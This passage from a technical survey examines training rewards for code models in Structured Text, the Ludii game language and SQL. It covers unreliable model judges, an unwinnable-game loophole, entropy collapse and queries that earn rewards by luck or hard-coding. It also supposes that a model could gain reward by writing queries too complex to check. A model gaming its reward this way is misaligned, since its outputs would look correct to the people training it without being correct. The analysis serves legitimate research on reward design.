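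The judge accepted only about 56% of the programs that compiled (39/70). If the 45% and 39% figures come from the same round, the judge also approved some programs that did not compile, about 6% of all programs and a fifth of the 30% that RuSTy rejected. That would contradict the ranking formula's assumption that a program with the right meaning always compiles.

The judge's prompt probably explains part of this. It called for logical, semantic and syntactic correctness but added, "You can tolerate minor mistakes or errors." A missing semicolon is a minor mistake, and arguably so is writing `ELSE` instead of `ELSIF`, though in the tank example that mistake would wear out a pump. The prompt also required the judge to output only a row of zeros and ones, which left it no room to work through a program before giving its verdict.

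In the latest version, GPT-3.5 provided the training signal and GPT-4 gave the final score. Haag and colleagues chose different models so that neither would evaluate its own performance, but both received the same prompt, which allowed them to overlook small mistakes. The first version names GPT-4 as the judge of meaning and does not clearly separate training from scoring. In both versions, the score for meaning is only partly independent of the training signal, and Haag and colleagues did not run any programs on test inputs. The compilation rate is more trustworthy, although it holds for RuSTy and may not hold for a vendor's own compiler. Haag and colleagues recommend adding unit and functional tests.

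### How reliable model judges are on code

Haag and colleagues assumed that judging is easier than writing, so a model that has seen hardly any Structured Text could still recognise a good program because the language resembles Pascal. The evidence is discouraging for the models they used. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge Java and Python functions and compared the verdicts with test results. GPT-4-turbo was the best of the eight, ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo, but accepted 50% of the wrong functions.

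Newer models do far better on short programs in popular languages. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, tested six current models on Python and Java. With corrected labels, the models accepted 1.0% of the wrong programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. The corrections mattered a great deal, because a judge that rightly rejects a defective program is scored as wrong if the program is labeled correct. The test code from an earlier study never called the assertions for one of its benchmarks, and Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had already passed a first audit of the labels.

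Verilog, a language for describing circuits, is closer to controller code because its programs also keep state from one clock tick to the next. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules, each containing one correct and one faulty module, and showed the models one module at a time. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. They differed much more in how many correct modules they rejected, from 2% to 59%. Some of these rejections came from misapplied language rules, and others from requirements that were not in the specification. The best model judged about 97% of the modules correctly.

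Three of the weaker judges gained 8 percentage points on average when they had to write their reasons before the verdict instead of after it. An instruction to trace the logic step by step helped only if the verdict came last. Taking the majority vote of five samples did not help, because judges, like Wen and colleagues' raters, repeat their mistakes, and the five votes were nearly always identical. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarizes earlier work that similarly found that verdicts on code change with the model, the task format and the prompt wording.

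For training, accepting wrong programs is usually worse than rejecting correct ones. Suppose that 20% of the programs that compile are correct. If a judge accepts all of these and half of the wrong ones, two thirds of the winners will be wrong. GPT-4.1 made the opposite error in Mahmud's experiment, rejecting 59% of the correct modules but accepting only 2% of the faulty ones. At those rates, about 85% of the winners would be correct, and about 13% of the losers would be correct programs that the judge wrongly rejected. This wastes data, but training would still mostly favor correct programs. The exception is when the judge always rejects the same legal construction, because the model then learns to avoid it.

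The least reassuring result comes from COBOL, an old business language. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges from IBM's production pipeline on 100 COBOL programs, each with several deliberate errors. The judges found between 45% and 63% of the errors. The true share may be lower, since the team counted only errors that the judge or a rule-based checker had found. The judges were especially likely to miss omissions, such as a file operation without a check that it succeeded. One of the four, gpt-oss-120b, missed fewer than 2% of the faulty modules in Mahmud's Verilog test. The tasks differ, because one fault is enough to reject a Verilog module, while the COBOL judges had to find every error. COBOL is also much rarer in training data.

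Fandina and colleagues then added the findings of the rule-based checker, which covers more than 30 known kinds of error, to the judges' prompts. The best judge now found 74% of the errors, but the judges missed 30% to 55% of the problems they had found without those findings. This is still an attractive way to use scarce DSL experts, because they write each rule once instead of inspecting every program.

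None of these studies covers Structured Text, but they make it possible to work out what the 56% could mean. Let $a$ be the share of correct programs that a judge accepts, $f$ the share of wrong programs that it accepts, and $p$ the true share of correct programs. The judge then accepts a share $s = ap + f(1-p)$ of all programs, and therefore

$$p = \frac{s-f}{a-f}$$

| Error rates borrowed from | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | True share if the judge accepts 56% |
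|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java and Python (Crupi and colleagues) | 50% | 100% (assumed) | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verilog (Mahmud) | 3.5% | 98% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Verilog (Mahmud) | 26% | 59% | 90% |

The same approval rate could come from a model that is right one time in nine or one that is right nine times in ten. These figures don't estimate the Siemens model's accuracy, since error rates from one language may not hold in another, but the lenient prompt makes the lower ones more plausible. Trustworthy test results for a few dozen programs would have narrowed the range considerably.

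### Running the program instead of asking a model

Work from 2026 mostly judges controller code by what it does. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 301 Structured Text tasks with hidden reference programs. Its evaluator runs the model's program and the reference on the same inputs and compares all outputs after every scan. Across eight language models and four ways of using them, 84.0% of the programs compiled and 72.1% behaved correctly, so about one in seven compiling programs was wrong. None of the eight models had special training in Structured Text for these tasks. For GPT-5.5 alone, 97% of programs compiled and 84% behaved correctly. The tasks differ from those at Siemens, but getting a program to compile is evidently no longer the main difficulty.

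One failure shows why the comparison has to cover every scan. GPT-4o wrote a four-bit shift register, in which each bit should pass its old value to the next. The program overwrote the first bit before passing on its old value, so all four bits took the new value at once. Two scans later, a reset set everything to zero and the outputs matched again. Of 157 such failures from five models, comparing only the last scan would have missed 98, and comparing every fifth scan would have missed 34.

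Chen and colleagues also propose a method that closely resembles one round of the Siemens pipeline. A model first writes a set of tests from the request. It then writes five programs in a separate context, without seeing the tests, and gets one chance to repair any that do not compile. The program that does best on the tests becomes the answer. This raised the share of correct answers from 74.6% to 83.3% without any training. The tests are fallible because a model that misreads the request may make the same mistake in both the tests and the programs.

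A plant's logs can serve as ready-made tests. Chang and Khan asked a model to reconstruct 47 programs from logs of their inputs and outputs. They used RuSTy's parser only to check syntax, and judged behaviour by replaying the recorded inputs. The reconstructed programs reproduced 43 of the 47 recordings exactly and matched the originals on 94% of scans with new random inputs. But one reconstructed pulse generator that had seemed perfect matched the original on only 13% of scans once the inputs triggered rarer behaviour. For 31 programs with such gaps, a second recording that covered rare events raised agreement on further inputs that triggered such events from 80% to 98%.

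Replaying a log cannot show how a machine would react to a different command. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) therefore connects the program to a simulated plant. In one example, the program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slightly slow, the lift rises without the workpiece, even though the commands came in the right order. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment.

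Several systems use a model checker, a tool that tests a program against a formal specification, but here too a language model can repeat its own mistake in the specification. Kim and colleagues describe a system that wrote both a controller program and the formal properties for checking it. The program passed the check, but both the program and the properties required the gripper to hold the workpiece until the receiver confirmed having it. In the plant, that confirmation could only come after the gripper let go, so the machine waited forever.

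People who write properties by hand also make mistakes. Before the experiment in *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), engineers found faulty checks in 43 of the 117 tasks. The system combined a compiler with tests on a running controller program, and a separate formal judge then scored the results. On average across seven language models, 72.6% of the programs passed, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier method. A program had to satisfy only 80% of the properties to pass, so some mistakes also get past this judge, though by a fixed rule. The advantage may also depend on the setup. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the system with GPT-4o and a limited budget, 45.9% of its programs behaved correctly on their tasks, compared with 72.8% for GPT-4o without it. They do not regard this as a full reproduction.

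A model judge is hardest to replace where nobody can run the code. In *Building Coding LLMs for Low, Mid-Resource and Proprietary Languages*, Misirlic, Innerebner and colleagues describe a pipeline for a company's private language in which a model judge chooses between two programs and DPO trains on its choices. They report better output in rare and proprietary languages and no improvement in Python, but their poster gives no figures. Being unable to run the code is now much less of a problem for Structured Text. Chen and colleagues, Chang and Khan, Kim and colleagues, and Tu and colleagues all ran programs to select, repair or score them, but none of them trained a model on the results. Their evaluators could supply pairs in which both programs compile but only one controls the pump correctly, the kind of pair that was scarcest in the early Siemens rounds.

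## The Ludii board-game language: a failed attempt and a later success

A controller program has a machine to run, so a test can show that it does the wrong thing. A new board game has no correct behaviour to test against. The board-game language Ludii covers more than 1,000 existing games. The keywords, called ludemes, stand for things that players would recognise, such as a board, a step or a line. Here is an invented relative of noughts and crosses, in which four in a row wins on a board of five by five squares:

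```
(game "Four on Five"
  (players 2)
  (equipment {
    (board (square 5))
    (piece "Stone" P1)
    (piece "Shell" P2) })
  (rules
    (play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))
    (end (if (is Line 4) (result Mover Win)))))
```

The `play` line lets a player add a piece to any empty square, and the `end` line makes the player who gets four in a row the winner. If a model writes 6 instead of 4 in the `end` line, the game still compiles and every move still works. But nobody can get six in a row on a board five squares wide, so every game ends in a draw.

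Most people would agree that this game is broken, but they would agree much less about which of two working games is better. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) calls game quality "inherently subjective". An automatic reward for new games therefore has to replace taste with things a computer can count.

### Counting what a good game has in common with others

Padula and Soemers had a computer play each generated game 100 times with random moves. A description that does not compile earns 0, and an unplayable game earns 0.1. For every other game they calculate three values between 0 and 1:

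- Balance ($B$) is 1 if all players win equally often and 0 if one player wins every time.
- Completion ($F$) is the share of games that end within 500 turns.
- Decisiveness ($D$) is the share of games that do not end in a draw.

Padula and Soemers call the final reward the geometric mean of these values, which would be $(BFD)^{1/3}$. The formula they print averages the cube roots instead:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(B^{1/3} + F^{1/3} + D^{1/3}\right)$$

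The two versions score the six-in-a-row game very differently. Neither player ever wins, so balance is perfect ($B = 1$). The board is full after 25 moves, so $F = 1$. Every game is a draw, so $D = 0$. The printed formula gives 2/3, while the geometric mean gives 0, which is lower than the reward for an unplayable game. The paper does not make clear which version the code used. With the printed formula, a model could get a good reward by writing games that nobody can win.

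Todd and colleagues combine six measures with a harmonic mean because it gives a low score to a game that does well on most measures but fails badly on one. They raise any value below 0.01 to 0.01 and use players that search ahead instead of moving at random. The six-in-a-row game fails on decisiveness and on strategic depth, which is how often a searching player beats a random one. Its score would be about 6/(4 + 200), or 0.03.

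GAVEL uses this score to guide an evolutionary search but does not train the language model on it. A model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 574 games, rewrites parts of existing games, and the search keeps the best game of each type. The search started from 14 games and ended with an average of 107 types of game that scored above 0.5, compared with 83 for the same model without the search. Such measures can evidently guide a search, but the team still needed experts to identify the interesting games among the high scorers. The score also did not detect that some generated games included equipment that no rule used, such as dice that are never rolled.

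### Film reviews, sums and the answer 23

Before turning to Ludii, Padula and Soemers tried PPO on two easier tasks. One was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-2 and Pythia, a model with 410 million parameters, improved steadily both with a learned reward model and with VADER, a rule-based program that scores the tone of a text. PPO could therefore work with a programmed reward in place of a learned one. A Llama code model with 13 billion parameters improved with neither, which Padula and Soemers suspect was due to a software problem. The models that improved could already write reviews, so PPO only had to change the tone.

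The other task was to add five random digits, combining two terms at each step. Here the model started with no training at all, and its vocabulary contained only the numbers from 0 to 45 and two symbols. If the model's expression differs from the correct total by $d$, it earns

$$R = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|d|/10}}$$

and an invalid expression earns 0. A correct total earns 1, one that is off by 3 earns 0.85, and one that is off by 10 earns 0.54. This reward is dense, and with so few symbols the model soon produced valid expressions.

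Without further help, however, it ended up answering 23 to every question. The average total is 22.5, so 23 is never very far off, and always answering 23 earns a reward of about 0.76. Taken literally, the formula would also give the full reward for copying the question, because each step leaves the total unchanged, but training did not lead to that either.

The model got stuck because it had stopped trying other answers. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

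$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because making rewarded answers more probable leaves less probability for the rest. The model then samples fewer alternatives, so it is less likely to find a better answer and becomes even more certain of the one it has, a process called entropy collapse. In a run logged in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

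Entropy collapse still occurs with newer algorithms. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes it as common in training with verifiable rewards, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why it also occurs with GRPO and recommends monitoring and controlling entropy throughout training. In GRPO, a collapsed model writes nearly the same answer several times, and when those answers all receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

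The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the entropy to the training objective, but this also rewards the model for being uncertain when only one answer is right. Padula and Soemers therefore proposed measuring the entropy of the model's average probabilities over a whole batch. Suppose a model answers 14 to one question and 31 to another, both with complete certainty. Its ordinary entropy is zero, but its batch entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. A model that answers 23 to both with certainty has zero entropy by either measure.

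With either term at a strength of 0.3, the model collapsed later and could do better than always answering 23, but it never learned to add reliably. Raising the ordinary term further seemed to make training unstable. Padula and Soemers consider the batch version more stable, but they tried too few settings to confirm this.

### Eleven runs without progress

For the Ludii task, Padula and Soemers removed a random bracketed part from an existing game's description, and the model had to fill the gap. The missing part could be a small expression or the whole description.

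SFT has to come first because an untrained model has almost no chance of writing a correct description and earning a reward. Suppose a description requires 40 correct choices in a row and mistakes are independent. A model that makes each choice correctly 98% of the time will get 45% of its descriptions right. At 90% per choice, it will get only 1.5% right, and at 50% practically none. Below a certain level of skill, small improvements therefore have almost no effect on the reward.

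SFT did not always get a model past that level. A version of GPT-2 with a special vocabulary of ludemes never earned a reward above zero. Pythia averaged more than 0.9, but mainly because most of the gaps in the descriptions were small. When at least a fifth of the description was missing, it averaged about 0.3, which left plenty of room for improvement.

Padula and Soemers ran PPO 11 times from this starting point, varying the strengths of the two entropy terms, and none of the runs improved the model. Runs with stronger entropy terms went wrong sooner, and restoring the KL penalty made no difference.

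Padula and Soemers suggest that these failures may have occurred because the model was too small or reinforcement learning was too unstable for such a task. The task itself may also have contributed. With a fifth of a game missing, most of the rules still come from its human designer, so the reward depends heavily on text that the model did not write. A flat reward does not explain the failures, since Pythia's average reward was already 0.3. Too little exploration is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the entropy terms didn't help.

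### Rebuilding a known game from its description

*Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (Tanaka and Simo-Serra, 2025) changed the model's task to writing the Ludii version of an existing game from an English description. The reward measured how closely the result played like the original game, so taste no longer mattered.

They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 410 training games of at most 500 tokens. SFT came first, partly because models without it often ignored the required output format. Then they trained with GRPO, using two rewards that they simply add together. The grammar reward is the share of the text that parses from the start:

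$$r_g = \frac{\text{length up to the first grammatical error}}{\text{length of the whole text}}$$

The grammar reward depends on the position of the first error, not on the number of errors. A 250-character description with its first error after 200 characters earns 0.8. The same error after 50 characters would earn it only 0.2, even if the rest were correct. This reward still distinguishes between failed attempts that would all have earned 0 under Padula and Soemers's.

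The concept reward compares five features of the generated game with those of the original: how often players have a choice of moves, how much of the board they use, how often games time out, how evenly players win, and how often there is a winner. The values come from random playouts, 50 for the original and 10 for the generated game. With $\hat c_i$ for the generated game and $c_i$ for the original, the reward for a playable game is

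$$r_c = 1 - 0.18\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i, \qquad p_i = 1 - \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\hat c_i - c_i}{0.3}\right)^2\right)$$

An unplayable game earns 0. Suppose the four-in-a-row game produces a winner in 60% of random playouts, and a model writes the six-in-a-row version, which never does. The difference of 0.6 gives a penalty of $1 - e^{-2}$, or 0.86. If the other four features match, the concept reward is 1 − 0.18 × 0.86, or about 0.84. A game that nobody can win therefore gets a total reward of 1.84 out of 2. GRPO can still use the missing 0.16, because it compares answers within a group, but the sum penalizes the mismatch much less than a geometric or harmonic mean would.

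A text that does not parse gets a reward below 1, one that parses but does not produce a playable game gets 1, and a playable game gets at least 1.1.

### More playable games, but not closer copies

Tanaka and Simo-Serra tested the model on 100 other games, with three random seeds:

| Method | Compiles | Playable | Concept distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples in the prompt, no training | 24.3% | 23.3% | 0.74 |
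| Grammar-guided decoding, no training | 11.7% | 10.3% | 0.81 |
| SFT | 54.3% | 52.0% | 0.51 |
| SFT, then GRPO with the grammar reward | 69.0% | 66.3% | 0.37 |
| SFT, then GRPO with both rewards | 71.3% | 70.3% | 0.33 |

The concept distance measures how much the generated game differs from the original across a long list of features, so lower is better. An unplayable game gets a distance of 1.

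GRPO raised the share of games that compile from 54.3% to 71.3%. The grammar reward alone accounts for 14.7 of these 17 points. Tanaka and Simo-Serra credit the concept reward with making the games more faithful to the originals, since it lowered the distance from 0.37 to 0.33. But it also raised the share of playable games by four points, which is enough to explain the whole difference. Among playable games only, the average distance works out at about 0.05 in each of the last three rows. The gain therefore came from having more games that work, and there is little sign that the working games became better copies. (The distances for the two untrained methods are lower than the scoring rule allows. With 89.7% of games unplayable, the average cannot be 0.81, so these two figures need some caution.)

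In one of the paper's own examples, the generated game description compiles and counts as playable, but no player can win. Tic-Tac-Mo is noughts and crosses for three players on a three-by-five board. The trained model wrote an almost correct description, but made the board one by five. A player needs three in a row to win, and with only five squares, none of the three players can place more than two pieces. Every game is therefore a draw, as in the invented six-in-a-row game. With another seed, the model got the board right.

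Puzzles remained difficult. Only 13 of the training games were puzzles, and the share of the model's puzzles that compiled rose from 16.7% to 27.8%. For games about getting pieces in a line, which had 113 training examples, the share rose from 76.2% to 89.3%. In the Knight's Tour, a knight has to visit every square of a chessboard once. The model's version compiled, but the knight moved incorrectly and had to start in the middle, and there was no way to win. The concept reward is also weaker for puzzles. It leaves out the two features that compare players, so if the weights stay the same, any playable puzzle whose playouts finish in time earns at least 0.46.

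### Why the later study succeeded

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Padula and Soemers | Tanaka and Simo-Serra |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Task | Fill a gap in a game | Write a whole game from an English description |
| Target | Any balanced, decisive game that ends | A particular existing game |
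| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO, four answers per request |
| Reward for text that does not compile | 0 | Share that parses from the start |

The denser reward is a plausible explanation, because the grammar reward alone brought most of the improvement in compilation. But Tanaka and Simo-Serra did not try GRPO with a plain pass-or-fail reward, and their model was also newer and more than three times as large. Nobody has run PPO on Qwen with the new rewards, or GRPO on Pythia with the old one, so the later success can't be attributed to any single change.

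The later success is more consistent with the earlier conclusion than it seems. GRPO went through the 410 training games once, with four answers per game, so the model learned from only 1,640 attempts. That is enough to make existing skills more reliable, but hardly enough to learn a language. The model had already learned most of its Ludii through SFT, and GRPO made a fairly modest change, which is the kind of use Padula and Soemers considered realistic for reinforcement learning.

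### Preventing syntax errors instead of punishing them

A model does not have to learn grammar through rewards if the software that runs it can rule out invalid text. The grammar-guided decoding in the results table, which comes from *Grammar-based Game Description Generation using Large Language Models* (Tanaka and Simo-Serra, 2024), is a loose version of this idea. The model predicts which grammar rules it will need and then writes a description. A parser keeps the text before the first error and lists the symbols that could follow. The model picks one and continues from there, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

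This method did badly with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, probably because such a small model cannot follow the long instructions. In the 2024 experiments, which used shorter games, it raised the compilation rate from 27.0% to 64.0% with Llama 3 8B and from 27.7% to 70.7% with GPT-4o. A 3-billion-parameter model gained only about nine percentage points. The method takes 144 seconds per game instead of 8, and it did not help with descriptions of 500 to 1,000 tokens.

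Strict grammar-constrained decoding works even if the model would not follow the grammar on its own. Before the model generates each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the others. The output then parses if the model finishes it.

The effect on meaning is less certain, because the software checks only one token ahead. Suppose the grammar allows two next tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 6% and 4%. Rescaling turns these into 60% and 40%. If only 1% of the model's likely continuations are valid after the first token, compared with 90% after the second, then a valid program from the model would begin with the second token 98% of the time. Yet the software chooses the first token more often, and then forces the model to continue with text to which it gives a low probability.

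*Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026) tested constrained decoding on four DSLs with six open models. Nearly all outputs became valid, and Gemma 4 26B's share of valid flowcharts rose from 1.1% to 100%. But on CLEVR, a small language for questions about images, Llama 3.3 70B answered 52.0% of questions correctly with the constraint and 58.0% without it. GPT-5.5, which ran without constraints, wrote valid syntax in at least 99% of cases in all four languages. For the strongest models, grammar may no longer be the main difficulty, at least in languages this small.

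A grammar also cannot rule out a Ludii game that moves an undefined piece. The same team therefore added a solver that checks, after each completed element, whether the program can still become consistent. If it cannot, the software goes back and the model tries again. This raised Llama's accuracy on CLEVR to 65.7%. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) more directly fills the grammar with the names that exist at that point, such as the columns of a database. This would have prevented the model from writing `veranda_lamp` in the porch-light example.

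All of this depends on having a complete grammar. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied a constraint for TypeScript, a general-purpose language, that rejects some legal code. In one program, the model needed to call a function, `isPalindrome`, before defining it. The constraint did not allow this, so the model called the built-in `isNaN` instead, and the program compiled but did the wrong thing. On one set of tasks, Qwen2.5-32B passed all tests 82.3% of the time without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Constrained decoding with a complete grammar for TOML, a configuration-file language, improved results, most of all for small models. Ludii has a published grammar, but many commercial languages do not. Cheang, Hulette and Kumar (2026), in *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic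 Programming with Guarantees*, learned grammars for three commercial query languages, mainly by observing which queries ran. Constrained decoding with these grammars improved results on eight of ten real tasks.

Biagiola and colleagues also show that rewarding validity alone can make programs less likely to be correct. They trained two models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 to programs that passed the constraint's type check and 0 to all others. On one set of tasks, the share of unconstrained programs that passed this check rose from 72% to 92%. But the smaller model's unconstrained programs passed all tests 3.7 percentage points less often than before. The team attributes this to the reward favouring programs that were valid but wrong. The grammar reward for Ludii caused no such visible drop, perhaps because SFT on the original games had already taught the model to match its output to the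 request.

Training can also combine constraints with rewards, so that software ensures every answer is grammatical and the reward measures only meaning. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trained small Llama models this way. An unchanged copy of the model supplied the reward by estimating how likely the answer was given the input and how well the input could be recovered from the answer. Across three tasks, scores averaged 9.8 points higher than with constrained decoding alone. None of the tasks involved a programming language, and changing the grammar would require new training. For Ludii, the same method would let the whole reward measure how a game plays, including whether anyone can win it.

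## Database queries: rewarding agreement with a reference answer

Tanaka and Simo-Serra could score a generated game because they had the original to compare it with. Most training for database queries relies on the same kind of comparison, which is simpler here because a query returns a table. SQL is the standard language for questioning databases that store their data in tables. A query names the columns it should return, the table they come from and the conditions a row must meet. Suppose a shop keeps a table called `orders`, and someone asks which customers have bought tea:

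```
SELECT DISTINCT customer
FROM orders
WHERE product = 'tea';
```

`DISTINCT` removes repeated rows. Larger queries combine several tables with `JOIN`, or calculate with functions such as `COUNT` and `AVG`.

Most research uses two collections of questions, each paired with a reference query. Spider has 10,181 questions about 200 databases, and BIRD has 12,751 about 95 databases, with short notes of background knowledge. The usual reward is 1 if the model's query $q$ and the reference query $q^*$ return matching results when run on one database $D$, and 0 otherwise. The share of test questions with a reward of 1 is called the execution accuracy. Comparing the text of the queries would be too strict because, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) illustrates, it would reject a query that lists the reference query's two conditions in the opposite order.

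### A missing DISTINCT

Suppose the model leaves out `DISTINCT`. Whether it still earns the reward depends on the data:

| | Rows in `orders` | Reference returns | Model's query returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database 1 | (Ana, tea), (Ben, tea), (Ana, coffee) | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Database 2 | (Ana, tea), (Ben, tea), (Ana, tea) | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, Ana |

The wrong query earns the full reward on database 1, because nobody there has bought tea twice. On database 2 it earns nothing if the comparison counts duplicates. BIRD's standard comparison treats the results as sets, which ignores duplicates, so no database would reveal this mistake. If the question had been how many customers bought tea, the missing `DISTINCT` would give 3 instead of 2 on database 2, and the results would differ under either comparison.

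*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) measured how often such luck occurs, using 1,814 faulty variants of reference queries for an artificial retail database. A single-database reward gave full credit to 29.5% of the variants when it counted duplicates. When it compared sets, it gave full credit to 37.5%, including all 203 variants that lacked a necessary `DISTINCT`. The share of faulty queries that passed fell from 29.2% on databases with 50 customers to 0.8% on those with 500. But real questions often concern a small part of the data, such as one city in one year, so a large database protects less than its size suggests.

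### Several databases instead of one

The usual remedy is a test suite of several databases with the same tables but different rows. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generate many random databases and keep a small selection that together exercise as much of the reference query as possible. A query then has to match on all of them:

$$R = \prod_{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{exec}(q, D_k) = \mathrm{exec}(q^*, D_k)\big]$$

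Testing queries on another database can only remove some from the accepted set. Accuracy on a test suite of databases is therefore an upper limit on true accuracy, and a much tighter limit than accuracy on a single database. Hidden tests for ordinary programs work the same way.

Rai and colleagues used such a suite as a training reward. Each hidden copy of the database contains one deliberate change, such as a repeat order, a refund or a new customer. With two copies chosen at random, the share of faulty queries that earned the full reward fell from 29.5% to 16.8%, and none of the 2,847 correct queries were rejected. Many of the faulty queries that still earned the full reward had a mistake unrelated to the change in either copy. When the team used their knowledge of the mistakes to choose the copies, the share fell to 1.5%. The random copies also caught nearly all cheating queries, such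 as those with a hard-coded answer, which a bigger database would not catch.

The better reward did not produce a better model. Rai and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3.35-billion-parameter model with three random seeds and a version of the reward that averages over the copies. On new questions about the same kind of database, 8.4% of its queries were correct, compared with 11.7% after training on one database. On Spider, training with the hidden copies scored 1.6 points higher. In both comparisons, one of the three seeds gave the opposite result. The team's explanation is that the two rewards disagreed on only 5–7% of the model's attempts, so there were few mistakes that only the stricter reward could catch.

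### What a procedure can decide about programs

Every test suite is finite, so it can miss inputs on which two programs disagree. A procedure that decides whether two programs always agree would avoid this problem, but such a procedure exists only for some languages.

In a general-purpose language such as Python, no reward can be guaranteed to go to exactly the correct programs. Returning the same result as the reference on every input is a property of what a program computes, rather than of its text. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can always finish and give the right answer for every program. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, and proof checkers such as Dafny's make use of them. The theorem also does not apply to a language as small as the porch-light one, where a checker can try every day of the week.

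For regular expressions, a small language for text patterns, a program can always determine whether two patterns match the same strings. For example, `(a|b)*` and `(a*b*)*` both match every string made of the letters a and b. The program turns each pattern into a machine with a fixed number of states and looks for a string that one machine accepts and the other rejects. The search always ends because there are only finitely many pairs of states to inspect. Training can therefore reward a pattern exactly when it matches the same strings as the reference. In bad cases the check takes extremely long, and the guarantee does not cover extensions such as backreferences, which many programming languages add.

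A procedure can also decide whether two simple database queries are equivalent. A conjunctive query only joins tables and requires certain values to be equal, with no negation, counting or `OR`. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed in 1977 how to compare two of them when duplicates don't matter. Their method runs both queries on a small database that contains only the rows the first query requires, with invented values where the query leaves them open. It then does the same with a database built from the second query. If the results match on both databases, they match on every database. For example, "customers who bought tea" requires a single row, (c, tea). "Customers who bought tea and also coffee" finds nothing in that database, so the two queries differ. When duplicates count, two conjunctive queries agree on every database only if they are essentially the same query with different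 names, which a procedure can also check.

Full SQL also has negation, as in "customers who never bought tea". Negation and joins are enough to make equivalence undecidable, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. An ordinary query finishes on every database, but there are infinitely many databases. A procedure that tries them from the smallest upwards will eventually find one on which two queries give different results, if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. A reward for full SQL can therefore guarantee that any query it rejects differs from the reference, but it cannot also guarantee that every query it accepts is equivalent.

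A practical compromise is to stop the search at a fixed size. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, did this with a tool called VeriEQL while training Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model. Over 300 training steps, VeriEQL found a difference from the reference in 32.8% of the queries that had earned the full reward on one database, and the share did not fall as the model improved. One of these queries averaged the prices of single items, while the reference averaged the totals of whole orders. Both gave the same number because the query was about a customer who had only ordered one item at a time.

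In Rai and colleagues' runs, only 5–8% of the rewarded queries were right by luck. This figure and the 32.8% come from different models and questions, and also from different standards of correctness. For nearly every training question, Rai and colleagues tried only two altered copies of a shop's data, while VeriEQL considers every small database that the rules of the tables permit, including many that no business would have. The 32.8% is best read as the share of rewarded queries that could return a wrong answer on some data.

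Zhu and Choi reduced the reward for a refuted query from 1 to 0.8, rather than to 0, because VeriEQL sometimes runs out of time and does not support every SQL feature. A query that it cannot process keeps the full reward, so in principle a model could gain a little by writing queries too complicated to check.

Even a perfect equivalence check would leave some faults alone. Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, point out that a needless subquery or an extra joined table often leaves the result unchanged, as the tangled negations did in porch-light rule E. They measure how well a reward $R$ separates queries with an error $e$ from queries without it:

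$$\mathrm{RES}(R,e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\big|$$

If this is zero, training does not systematically remove the error. In their simulation of GRPO, condition errors, which usually changed the result, fell from 30% of queries to 0.4%, while join errors that never changed the result stayed at 20%. The simulated model is just two error probabilities, so the simulation illustrates the argument but does not test it on a language model.

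### Three rewards for SQL

Early work on reinforcement learning for SQL in 2025 used rewards that varied widely in complexity. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, were concerned that an execution reward alone would be too sparse, so they added five other terms. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SQL-R1*, used four terms with penalties. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, used a reward based on little more than comparing query results with those of the reference. All three groups trained their models with GRPO.

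| | Reasoning-SQL | SQL-R1 | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result matches the reference | 3 | 3 (−3 if wrong) | 1 |
| Query runs | 1 | 2 (−2 if not) | 0.1 if the result is wrong |
| Answer has the required format | 1 | 1 (−1 if not) | – |
| Other terms | Model judge up to 2; same tables and columns up to 1; same word pairs up to 1 | Length, up to 1.5, only if the result is right | – |
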